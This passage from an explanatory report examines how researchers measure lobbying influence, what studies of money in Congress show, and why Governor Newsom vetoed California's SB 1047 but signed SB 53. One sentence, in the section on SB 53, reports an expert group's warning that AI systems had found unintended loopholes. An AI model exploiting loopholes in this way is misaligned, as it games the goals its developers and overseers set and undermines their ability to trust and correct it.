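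As an invented example, suppose a company wants a maximum fine of $1 million, a bill starts with $10 million, and the governor signs it with $3 million. The maximum fine started $9 million above the company's ideal and ended $2 million above it, so the company scores a gain of $7 million.

This method can detect influence that nobody saw, including secret lobbying and structural power, because its effects should show in the outcome. But the score doesn't explain why the fine fell, since the sponsor might have cut it after hearing from a law professor. Companies may also ask for more than they want because they expect to compromise, which distorts the measure. A simple count gives every issue equal weight, so a company that won only the one clause it cared about would appear to have lost.

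In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall tested several measures of lobbying success on simulations and European data and showed that the choice of measure affects the findings. A company might dislike a federal safety law but still prefer it to a different law in every state. If Congress passed the law, the company would have lost compared with its ideal outcome but won compared with what it would otherwise have faced.

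CalMatters used a rough form of preference attainment when it calculated success rates for California lobbying in 2023 and 2024. The Western States Petroleum Association, which spent more than $17.3 million in 2024, got the outcome it wanted on two-thirds of the 18 bills on which it took a public position. Two unions that each spent a little over $3 million got the outcomes they wanted nearly 70% of the time, on hundreds of bills. Success rates can't show whether the unions' money worked better, because a group can raise its rate by supporting bills that were going to pass anyway.

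### Asking the people involved

Researchers can also ask lobbyists, officials or outside experts who had influence. This is fairly cheap, and the answers can cover every route at once, from private meetings to campaign money. But the answers measure what people believe about influence, and respondents have reasons to mislead. A lobbyist may exaggerate to impress members or play down success to avoid provoking opponents, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them. Dür reports that campaign groups working on European trade policy complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the campaign groups. Sacha Haworth and David Sacks describe AI politics in much the same way.

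*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the main interview study of AI policy. It draws on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed each one a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

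Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying meetings and private dinners, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in nine. Donations and gifts came up in only four. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence producing policy against the public interest, and most interviewees did not think this had already happened to American AI policy. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the motive Sacks attributes to Anthropic.

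These counts show which routes the experts thought important, not how much any route changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and the prepared list may have steered some answers. The interviews also took place before the California Senate first voted on SB 1047 and before the AI super PACs existed, so the four mentions of donations are weak evidence about 2026. One further interviewee expected donations to matter later. Another said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as a sign that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the firm was signaling its position to legislators before it had spent much on elections.

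In a newer project, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers analysed news articles and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", many of them familiar from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but a company's use of a tactic doesn't show that it worked.

### Following one decision

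Process tracing means testing rival explanations of a single case against documents and the order of events. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, whom it contacted and when, how officials responded, and whether the result matched the request. It suits SB 1047 well because the question is why one person, Governor Newsom, vetoed the bill.

Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If lobbying persuaded a governor to veto a bill, he must have been undecided or leaning toward signing it when the lobbyists reached him. A dated memo showing that he had already decided on a veto would rule out any later lobbying as the cause. Methodologists call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to get through the hoop to survive. Passing the test doesn't prove much, since several rival explanations may also pass.

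Some evidence would come close to proving that money decided a bill. For example, a governor's office might have a signing statement ready for release, get a call from a major donor, and then receive a note from the chief of staff saying that the bill was off because of the call. Such "smoking gun" evidence is rare even when money did decide the bill, so failing to find it should not count for much against that explanation.

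Most published cases rely on weaker evidence. Dür describes a well-known study by Maria Green Cowles, which argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the EU's single market. Her evidence was the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Access and timing would look much the same if the leaders had wanted the treaty anyway.

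Researchers also disagree about when a group counts as influential. In another case Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum helped block a European fund for pollution damage that it had strongly opposed. The study's author thought the forum was not especially influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. He seems to be right, and this matters for AI bills because a small change to a computing threshold can decide which companies a law covers.

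Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because researchers miss steps that happened in private, and expects preference attainment to overestimate it. He recommends combining the two methods, but admits that it is unclear what to do when their results conflict. Findings are also hard to generalise, because researchers tend to pick the fights that attracted the most attention, and SB 1047 attracted far more than most bills.

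### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Take a safety bill that a governor has vetoed, and let D be the claim that lobbying decided it, so that he would have signed if nobody had lobbied against it. A reader starts out thinking D is 40% likely. She then learns that companies lobbied heavily before the veto, which is evidence E. The rule is:

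P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose heavy lobbying was 95% likely if D is true and 90% likely if D is false, because companies would have fought such a bill either way. Evidence of heavy lobbying then raises the reader's estimate that D is true only slightly, from 40% to 0.95 × 0.40 ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 41%.

Suppose a search of the governor's files turns up a document showing that he planned to sign and changed his mind because of the lobbying. Such documents seldom exist, so she puts the chance of finding one at 20% even if D is true. If D is false, she puts it at 1%, to allow for a forged or misleading paper. Each search in the table starts from her new estimate of 41%, and the calculation assumes that the amount of lobbying does not itself affect the chance of finding a document.

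| What the reader learns | Chance if lobbying decided the veto | Chance if it did not | Her estimate of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lobbied heavily | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| A full search then finds the document | 20% | 1% | 93% |
| A full search finds no document | 80% | 99% | 36% |

The size of the lobbying campaign would be better evidence if companies rarely lobbied that hard. If the chance of heavy lobbying when D is false were 30%, the first estimate would rise to 68%. A chance as low as 30% is hard to defend for SB 1047, since the companies had strong reasons to oppose the bill whatever the governor was thinking.

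### Records the public cannot see

A full search for a document showing that money decided a bill is usually impossible. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts preliminary drafts and legislators' correspondence from disclosure, and the state's Public Records Act exempts letters to and from the governor's office. In 1991 the California Supreme Court let Governor George Deukmejian withhold his appointment calendars from the Los Angeles Times, although governors can choose to release theirs. Lobbying reports also leave out which offices a lobbyist met. If nobody can look for such a document, its absence from the public record should not lower the reader's estimate of the chance that money decided the bill.

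Non-disclosure agreements can also keep people from giving interviews. LAist's *California Lawmakers Keep Killing Bills By Not Voting On Them* describes negotiations over a minimum wage law for fast-food workers in which participants signed such agreements and could face legal action if they talked. A Republican assemblyman proposed banning these agreements in legislative negotiations. Only one Democrat voted against his bill, but it died in committee in 2024 because five others did not vote.

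### What votes can and cannot show

A California bill needs a majority of all members of a committee or chamber, not just those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. LAist reports that at least 15 bills failed this way in 2023. Some legislators withhold their votes to be polite to a colleague, and critics say the practice lets them avoid responsibility. The legislature's website does not distinguish members who declined to vote from those who were absent or formally abstained.

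The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, publishes a scorecard that counts legislators who did not vote on a bill it opposed as agreeing with the Chamber, unless they were absent that day (CalChamber 2024). For the Senate's 32–1 vote on SB 1047 in May 2024, the scorecard lists six senators as not voting and one as absent. The single "no" vote therefore probably understates the early opposition. Nine senators voted against the bill in August, but several of them may already have opposed it in May, so that summer's lobbying may not have changed the minds of most of the eight additional opponents.

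Sources differ on the final vote totals. CalChamber gives 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, rather than the 49–15 and 29–9 given earlier. On either count, 16 of the Assembly's 80 seats recorded no vote. A researcher who leaves those members out may exclude the ones who felt torn between voters and donors, but counting them all as opponents would include anyone who was ill.

Regression, the standard statistical method for studying votes and contributions, estimates how much more likely a legislator is to oppose a bill for each extra dollar received, holding constant factors such as party and district. It can adjust only for what the researcher has measured. De Figueiredo and Richter give the example of a company that lobbies and is also in a key legislator's district. If the data leave out the location, the estimated effect of lobbying will include the effect of location.

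The effect of lobbying is also hard to measure because groups that lobby tend to keep doing it. A firm that lobbied last year has a 92% chance of lobbying this year. If a group spends $100,000 every year and wins a $1 million contract every year, no one can tell whether the spending brought in the contract, because neither changes. A second difficulty is that groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed. Only about 10% of publicly traded firms lobby on their own behalf. If the others hold back because they expect to gain nothing, results from the 10% will make lobbying look more effective than it would be for the rest.

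The frontier safety bills pose an added difficulty because few of the votes were close. The US Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. When nearly all members vote the same way, differences in the money members received cannot explain their votes. With a veto, there is only one decision to study.

Quantitative work on AI policy can use larger samples if it studies something other than votes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, and it found little evidence that comments alone let companies control what regulators know. That is a reason to doubt one route of influence, but the study measured citations,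 not spending or changes to the rules. A company with access to officials also may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

### Natural experiments

The best statistical evidence comes from events that change political influence for reasons unrelated to the decision being studied. In work that de Figueiredo and Richter review, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator retired or lost an election, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 23%. The lobbyists' skills had presumably not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. This is good evidence that clients value access, though it doesn't show that access changed any law.

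Seema Jayachandran studied share prices after Senator James Jeffords unexpectedly left the Republican Party in May 2001, giving Democrats control of the Senate. Shares of companies that had donated mainly to Republicans did worse than their earlier behaviour predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz used an informal version of the same method when he looked at AI companies' share prices around the SB 1047 veto. A price change after the veto could have shown that the bill mattered to a company, but not that the company had caused the veto.

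A third approach uses an outside factor that affects how much a group lobbies but has no direct effect on what it gets. De Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied universities seeking earmarks, the grants that members of Congress write into spending bills for particular recipients. As that factor, they used the overhead rates that universities negotiate with federal agencies. They argued that higher rates give a university more reason to lobby but do not themselves produce earmarks. The method fails if that argument is wrong, for example if well-connected universities also negotiate better rates.

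For AI bills, the equivalent would be a sudden drop in lobbying in one state for reasons unrelated to its bill, for example because a lobbyist close to the governor fell ill just before a decision. Comparing California with New York or Illinois is easier but less convincing, because the companies chose how much to spend in each state and presumably took the governor and the bill into account.

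## What research on other industries shows about money and legislation

Economists and political scientists have studied the effect of money on legislation for half a century, mostly in Congress and in older industries such as farming, energy and banking. They have usually found a smaller effect than people on either side of the AI debate assume. But their work also suggests which conditions give money the most influence, and the AI bills differ a good deal in how far they meet those conditions.

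### Why companies give so little

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics. If contributions bought policy, companies were passing up large returns by giving so little. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisits the question using figures from the 2000 elections. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million, while the government awarded about $134 billion in defence contracts. Around 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

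In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder conclude that contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' interests. They also analyzed House members' records from 1978 to 1994, using the 0-to-100 score that the US Chamber of Commerce gives members for voting with it. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by two points at most, whereas replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

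Most of the $3 billion came from individuals, who gave about $115 each on average. Ansolabehere and colleagues think these people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about it and can afford to. The researchers also think small donors weaken interest groups, because a candidate who loses a PAC's contribution can raise the money elsewhere.

One study in their survey, however, by Thomas Stratmann, estimated that the House would have voted 210–203 to end the sugar subsidy in 1985 without the sugar industry's contributions. Instead, the subsidy survived by 267–146. The industry had given $192,000 and gained more than $5 billion over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues treat returns that high as a reason for doubt, since other industries should have rushed to copy the sugar industry. The objection is fair, but a subsidy that few voters notice is also the kind of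 issue on which one would expect money to influence votes.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, later looked at companies instead of legislators. It compared companies that had backed narrow winners with companies that had backed narrow losers, because the result of a very close election is largely luck. If winners did favours for their donors, investors should have bid up the first group's shares. The study found no evidence that this happened. A single new member of Congress can't do much for a large company, though, so this result is better evidence about individual favours than about an industry's combined influence.

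If AI resembles these industries, party and district should explain most votes on safety bills, and contributions only a few. Companies should also be spending more on lobbying than on elections, as interest groups did in 1997 and 1998, when they spent about ten times as much on federal lobbying as on PAC contributions. In California in 2025, however, Meta put far more into political committees than into lobbying.

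### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied more than recorded votes and famous fights. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid fees for social workers' visits to nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone involved into 214 "sides" by the outcome they wanted, and followed each issue for about four years. In a later conference paper, team member Beth Leech and her co-author Madeline Pfaff call it the largest study of its kind.

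Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. They argue that if money bought results, the split should have been closer to 80/20, or at least 60/40.

Existing policy had a much clearer advantage. Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. One failed campaign tried to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telecoms companies funded the campaign, consumer groups joined it, nobody organised against it, and only two members of the House voted no. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and the bill died in committee.

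The researchers give several reasons why money predicted so little. Strong campaigns tend to provoke strong opposition, so the two sides were often evenly matched. Rich and poor groups joined the same coalitions, whose members win or lose together. Current policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy group may be defending advantages it won years ago. The Cato Institute's review of the book adds that money does secure a place in the process, and that issues affecting the poor hardly appear on the agenda.

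Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. When the richer side was defending existing policy, it won in six of seven cases. When it wanted change, it got some change in five of 12. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when the imbalance is large. That seems to overstate the success of wealthy groups seeking change, because five of 12 is about the same as the rate of change across all the issues after four years.

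Their statistical model separates the effect of resources from other influences, such as the position of the president's administration. The table shows its estimates of each side's chance of success after two years.

| Side | What differs | Lower or absent | Higher or present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Resource advantage over opponents | 76% | 94% |
| Seeking change | Resource advantage over opponents | 17% | 32% |
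| Defending existing policy | Administration pushes for change | 88% | 29% |
| Seeking change | Administration defends existing policy | 24% | 6% |

The resource rows compare a side near the bottom of the range (the 20th percentile) with one near the top (the 80th). Extra resources added 18 percentage points for defenders and 15 for challengers, a small difference. Money looks better at blocking mainly because defenders start far ahead. In the first two years, well-funded defenders almost always won, while well-funded challengers still lost two times out of three. After four years, the defenders' benefit from money was weaker and the challengers' had disappeared.

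The administration's position mattered far more than money. A governor with a veto plays a similar role in a state, so these results suggest that a governor's position should predict a safety bill's fate better than company spending. The results fit federal preemption less well, since Congress has not passed it despite the Trump administration's support.

One smaller comparison is somewhat encouraging for AI safety groups. On 16 issues, business without allies opposed citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and it won only nine. It won nine of 11 disputes against unions.

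### Helping allies and getting a hearing

Lobbyists often lobby legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their job is mainly to persuade. Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain this in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* by treating lobbying as a grant of labour and information. Legislators care about many issues but have small staffs, so a lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text lets an ally do more on the issue they share, without changing the ally's opinions.

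This model is theoretical, but the interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues contain good examples of it. On one issue, an outside group helped draw up a list of members to approach, and a sympathetic congressman and his staff did much of the lobbying. In another interview, a lobbyist said that a close ally had voted his way on a bill but refused to try to win over colleagues, because the ally hoped to raise money from business, especially high technology. A study of votes would not have detected money's effect on that legislator.

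The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig finds the subsidy model more troubling than its inventors do. According to a passage by Matt Yglesias, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), Lessig argues that only some causes can afford this kind of help. Legislators arrive caring about several issues and drift toward the ones that moneyed interests also support, so the agenda changes even though nobody takes a bribe.

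For AI bills, the model implies that companies mostly helped legislators who were already sceptical of regulation, and that safety groups helped the bills' sponsors. Economic Security California Action's co-sponsorship of SB 1047 fits this description. Under the model, spending could also affect how hard legislators work on a bill, which amendments they have ready and which bills they drop, even if it changes no votes.

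Campaign money may help a group get the first meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised field experiment on this question. The political organisation CREDO asked 191 congressional offices for meetings in their districts with CREDO members who had donated to campaigns, and chose at random which offices to tell about the donations. According to the report on Election Law Blog, the member of Congress or chief of staff attended in 2.4% of cases when the office thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, and in 12.5% when it knew they were donors.

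Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that donors get better access. But the percentages represent fewer than two dozen meetings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman point out that these donors were not famous or especially rich, and suggest that big donors must get meetings much more easily, which is plausible but untested in their study. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors. The two results don't really conflict, because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests but can choose whom to meet.

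According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a meeting is valuable mainly because it can lead to influence over later stages, starting with the drafting of a bill and the committee sessions where members amend it. If so, AI companies' money should affect a bill's definitions, thresholds and penalties before it affects the final vote.

### How a small effect can earn a large return

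Another possible answer to Tullock's puzzle is that money has a small effect on something very valuable. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on every federal energy bill in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. She estimated that the spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return on it was over 130%.

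An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a safety bill would cost a company $500 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The company spends $1 million on lobbying, which lowers the chance to 39.5%. That reduces the bill's expected cost to the company by $2.5 million, for an expected profit of $1.5 million after the lobbying expense. But the lobbying would change the bill's fate only once in 200 such cases.

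Kang's estimates are averages from a single industry, and lobbying may have decided a few of the bills they cover. Still, they suggest that it would be unusual for money to have killed a particular AI bill.

### When business wins

The best-known evidence that business and the rich dominate American policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, checked whether each happened within four years, and compared the results with the views of middle-income people, affluent people and major interest groups. Business groups and the affluent each had substantial independent influence, while middle-income people had almost none once the researchers accounted for the other groups' views.

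Critics objected that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. That rate is far from domination, but it has little bearing on the finding about business groups. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias toward existing policy. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. By that standard, it would be quite ordinary for a bill with 62% support, as SB 1047 had in one poll, to fail.

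Gilens and Page seem to contradict Baumgartner and his team, who found that resources had little effect. The Sunlight Foundation reconciles the two findings by distinguishing a group's position from its spending. The positions of a few long-established groups may affect what becomes law even though spending on opposing sides cancels out. AI developers that had no federal lobbyists a few years ago would not have been among those groups, but Google and Meta might be.

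The political scientist Mark Smith studied the issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce could take a strong position without dividing its members, such as labour law and workplace safety. He found that the Chamber largely failed to get what it wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues' explanation is that an issue that unites all of business also unites its opponents, including consumers, environmentalists and unions. Such issues tend to be ideological and partisan, so voters have opinions about them and politicians pay attention to those opinions.

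Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has more influence over an issue when the public pays little attention to it. He compared struggles over corporate takeover rules in several rich countries and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public ignored the subject. Politicians had no electoral reason to master a technical issue, so they relied on the managers' expertise and left much of the work to committees or informal bodies. Once an issue became prominent, politicians could gain votes by opposing business, which then had less of an advantage.

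These accounts often make the same prediction, because issues that unite business usually become prominent. They differ on a bill that affects only a few companies. Smith's finding gives no reason to expect a public backlash when five AI developers lobby together over an audit requirement, whereas Culpepper would expect one if newspapers covered the issue. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws fits both accounts. It would have eased rules on landlords and employers as well as AI developers, it became prominent, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

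Among the 98 issues they studied, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between an issue's salience and whether policy changed. This does not directly support Culpepper, but his claim is about who benefits, not whether policy changes. Deadlock on a prominent issue could be a victory for business in one case and a defeat in another.

### Newer work on rules and technology

Some recent research looks at the rules federal agencies write, where details matter most. Tran and colleagues review this work as background to their study of comments on AI proposals. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over rules. Later studies by Susan Yackee and others, using more data, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters did have such influence. Some caution is needed, because a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found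 that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a public comment. Agencies may answer wealthy groups at length partly to protect themselves in court.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the best-organised groups shape new technology laws, so firms such as Google and Facebook will help to write the rules meant to restrain them. Companies might then want regulation in order to hold back competitors, the motive Sacks attributes to Anthropic. Dickinson presents this as a reason to rely on general law. He draws on older theories of regulation and mostly argues for his claim rather than testing it. It doesn't fit the frontier bills well, since several of them exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties.

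### What the AI cases should look like

The expectation this research supports best is that industry money blocks bills more easily than it passes them, so companies should have had more success stopping AI safety bills than persuading Congress to override state laws. Money also probably changes the details of bills more than it changes votes, although most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have found weak effects on votes and better access for donors, but few have traced a company's money to a clause. The expectation that money has less influence as an issue gets more public attention comes mainly from Smith's and Culpepper's work. Baumgartner's results neither confirm nor contradict it.

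AI might not follow the pattern for several reasons, the most obvious being the scale of election spending. In the 2000 elections, all PACs together spent about $20 million on independent expenditures. The two main AI networks spent at least $117 million in 2026, nearly six times as much before adjusting for inflation. A candidate could easily replace the average PAC contribution of 2000, which was $1,700, but few could raise enough from small donors to answer hostile advertising on the scale that Alex Bores faced. However, Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that an extra $100,000 moves the result of a typical House race by no more than one percentage point. Those estimates predate super PACs and may not apply to primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

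The AI industry is also divided. Anthropic has paid for advocacy on the opposite side from investors in OpenAI. Business interests usually appeared on more than one side of the 98 issues too, which is one reason resources predicted so little.

Frontier AI was also a new subject. On about two-thirds of the 98 issues, advocates had been active for at least two years before the researchers began studying them, and most officials had taken sides. In 2023, few legislators had a settled view of frontier AI, and legislators depended on developers for much of what they knew about it. Lobbyists may therefore have had a better chance of changing minds than in an old dispute about trade or energy.

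Nearly all of these findings about bills come from studies of Congress, whereas the AI safety laws come from the states. Existing policy has an advantage in state legislatures too. Most state AI bills introduced in 2025 failed, although many may have been duplicates or symbolic. In 2024 the advantage of existing policy helped the companies, because California had no frontier safety law and they only needed to keep it that way. Since Newsom signed SB 53, the same advantage has protected state laws against companies that want Congress to override them.

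## Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and many of the same companies and trade groups lobbied on both. No other pair of frontier AI bills comes as close to a controlled comparison. Anything that stayed the same, such as Newsom's friendships with technology investors, can't by itself explain why the outcome changed, though it might explain why he would accept one kind of bill and not another. But the bill's contents, the companies' positions, the expert advice and the politics in Washington all changed within the same 12 months, so their effects are hard to separate.

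### The power of one signature

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a law can change, and California's governor is the last one a bill reaches. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied Newsom's office heavily during the month he had to decide on SB 1047. He vetoed it a day before the deadline, which the law firm Linklaters gave as 30 September. A California bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, so Newsom had to veto SB 1047 to stop it.

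The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so since around 1980. Supporters of SB 1047 had the 27 votes they would have needed in the Senate but were five or six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly. They might have found those votes among the 16 members who had not recorded a vote, but only if dozens of Democrats were also willing to defy a governor of their own party.

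A governor who vetoes a bill sends it back with his objections. Nobody can make him give his real reasons, or all of them.

The power to veto also shapes bills before they reach the governor. In 2024 Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed an AI bill by threatening to veto it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Sponsors therefore have good reason to negotiate with the governor early. Newsom had influenced SB 53 before it reached his desk. When he signed it, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

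### The campaign against SB 1047

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, Pluribus News reported. In a Senate tally, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The legislature passed the bill anyway, so opponents had to persuade Newsom to veto it.

Google's record lobbying that summer had less to do with SB 1047 than its size and timing suggest. The company spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, up from an average of about $261,000 in the two previous quarters, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. It paid $7 million of that to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, which both ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism. Payments to the two groups made up 91% of the total, and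 the remaining $950,000 or so covered Google's other lobbying, on more than 30 bills.

Google had a lot at stake in the journalism fight, since one of the bills would have raised $500 million a year from large platforms, by its author's estimate. The legislature shelved the proposals after Google agreed to put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms. Wiener told LAist that Google's work against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. His account is somewhat more credible because he had a reason to blame Google's money for the veto.

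Total spending is a poor measure of influence when the aim is to persuade one man, because a well-connected lobbyist costs far less than a television campaign. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist, Jason Kinney, was close to Newsom, who had attended Kinney's birthday party in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, lobbied formally in California for the first time and also chose a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to The American Prospect. Both firms had invested in OpenAI. Opponents could almost certainly reach the governor, but no public record shows what they told him or whether he changed his mind afterwards.

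Newsom had ties to technology donors before the bill was introduced. More than half a dozen executives and investors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, each gave over $100,000 to help him survive the 2021 recall, the Los Angeles Times reported. One of them, Ron Conway, had also supported Wiener, according to White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico account of the veto. Wiener still wrote the bill and fought for it, so anyone who attributes the veto to Conway's support has to explain why that support would have swayed Newsom but not Wiener.

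Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi published her own statement against it the next day. Zoe Lofgren organised the letter, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna were among the signers. The American Prospect examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of these three and counted $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, plus $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. Google and its employees gave nearly $1 million of the total.

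The total of $4.2 million covers the three members' whole careers, includes employees' personal donations and leaves out the other five signers. All three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they had reason to defend its companies even without the donations. White and Korte reported that Lofgren personally lobbied state legislators before a key vote, but the bill passed. If the members of Congress had any effect, it was probably on Newsom, who was close to Pelosi.

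The bill also had famous supporters. The actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, as did Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 disappointed the union, but in the same month he signed bills giving performers more control over digital copies of themselves.

In public, Newsom sounded undecided but worried. At the Salesforce conference in mid-September, he described listening backstage as two AI experts argued for and against the bill. He said the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. In an interview there with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, he warned that signing "the wrong bills" over several years could weaken California's competitive position.

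In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill's design and also discussed whether a state should act at all. He accepted that California might need its own rules, especially if Congress did nothing, but wanted them to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He cited ongoing work at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and promised to keep working with the legislature.

### From liability to transparency

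Teri Olle doubted that the expert group Newsom announced with his veto would produce "anything meaningful", because Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, was to help lead it. In June 2025 the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. It warned that competition between developers was undermining safety and that AI systems had found unintended loopholes, KQED reported.

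SB 53 followed much of that advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The table compares it with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models that cost more than $100 million | Those with the most advanced models, with the main duties on companies above $500 million in revenue |
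| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish safety protocols and report incidents |
| If a model causes a catastrophe | Developer could be liable if its safeguards fell short | No new liability for the harm itself |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Anthropic | Said benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed |
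| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed it | Opposed it |

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade association TechNet opposed it. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, argued in July that California should base its standards on "empirical risk and measurable harm", according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI transparency law*. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta.

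This time Newsom signed about two weeks before his deadline. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report a "roadmap" and said that California could offer a model while the country had no national AI safety standards. If Congress later adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them.

### Was it the design?

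Newsom signed SB 53 even though several trade groups opposed it, which is some evidence that he based his decisions on the bills' design. But SB 53 doesn't fix the main flaw he found in SB 1047.

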